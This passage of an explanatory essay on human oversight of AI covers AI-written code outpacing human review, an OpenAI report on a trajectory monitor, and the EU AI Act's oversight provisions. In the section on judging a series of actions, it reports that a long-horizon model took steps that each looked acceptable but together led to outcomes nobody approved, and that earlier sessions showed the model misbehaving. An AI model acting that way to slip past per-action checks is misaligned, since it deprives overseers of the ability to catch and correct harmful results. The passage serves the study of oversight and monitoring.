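These results suggest that an overseer can direct an agent without being able to do its work, as long as she understands what the work is for. But the measures of expertise and success aren't fully independent, because the model's expertise ratings depended partly on what people asked Claude to check, and people who ask for checks are more likely to leave evidence of success. The study also couldn't determine whether anyone used the results, and it left out sessions in which agents ran without human participation.

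### More code than people can read

Programmers normally submit a change to shared software as a *pull request*, which lets colleagues review it before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

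The company reached the target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level then, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
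| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did more reviewing than before. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, 21% of the new total is about two thirds more than 39% of the old one. But the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of the new. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and soon after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. These findings offer only limited reassurance, because the measures miss unnoticed defects, service failures, and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covered a single company with unlimited spending on AI tools, so other firms may see smaller effects.

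The trend extends beyond that company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, a share that hardly changed over time. For a group of developers labelled "fleet operators" in the study, presumably because they run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

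Even a recorded human review may not be an independent check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that people who take part in reviewing an AI-written change often steer the agent instead of examining its code. Steering may be a reasonable use of their time, but a company that counts it as review will overestimate how much of its code anyone has checked.

### Judging a series of actions as a whole

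Rules about single actions can fail even when somebody checks every action. A purchasing agent's slight preference for one supplier may not show in any single order, but the owner could see it immediately in a chart of the year's spending by supplier.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model designed to work on its own for very long periods could take steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that examines the series of steps as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

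OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the safeguards in response to failures of this kind, so the replay doesn't show how well they would catch a new kind.

A monitor of this sort leaves the user with less to do than approving each step would. She has to recognise where a series of actions is heading and decide whether she wants that result. She still has to read the alerts, and if most of them are false alarms, she may start dismissing them the way people dismiss requests for approval.

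### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires designers to build high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

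In the Act's original wording, which the legal site activemind.legal reproduces, the system must enable its overseers to:

- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which is called *automation bias*;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

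An overseer can have all these powers without approving every output. Requiring a safe state also deals with the half-moved customer records, because designers must then plan for a sudden stop. But although the law can ensure that she is able to overrule the system, it can't ensure that she knows when to, because interpreting and overriding an output require judgement that she lacks when the system outperforms her. A veto over single decisions can add more errors than it removes.

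An overseer who learns that automation bias makes her trust the system too much may reject more of its decisions, but knowing this doesn't help her tell the bad ones from the good ones.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a different criticism, that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. The reviewers at He and colleagues' company had twice as many pull requests to review as before. Some probably knew they were approving too much without comment, but knowing it wouldn't have given them more time to read.
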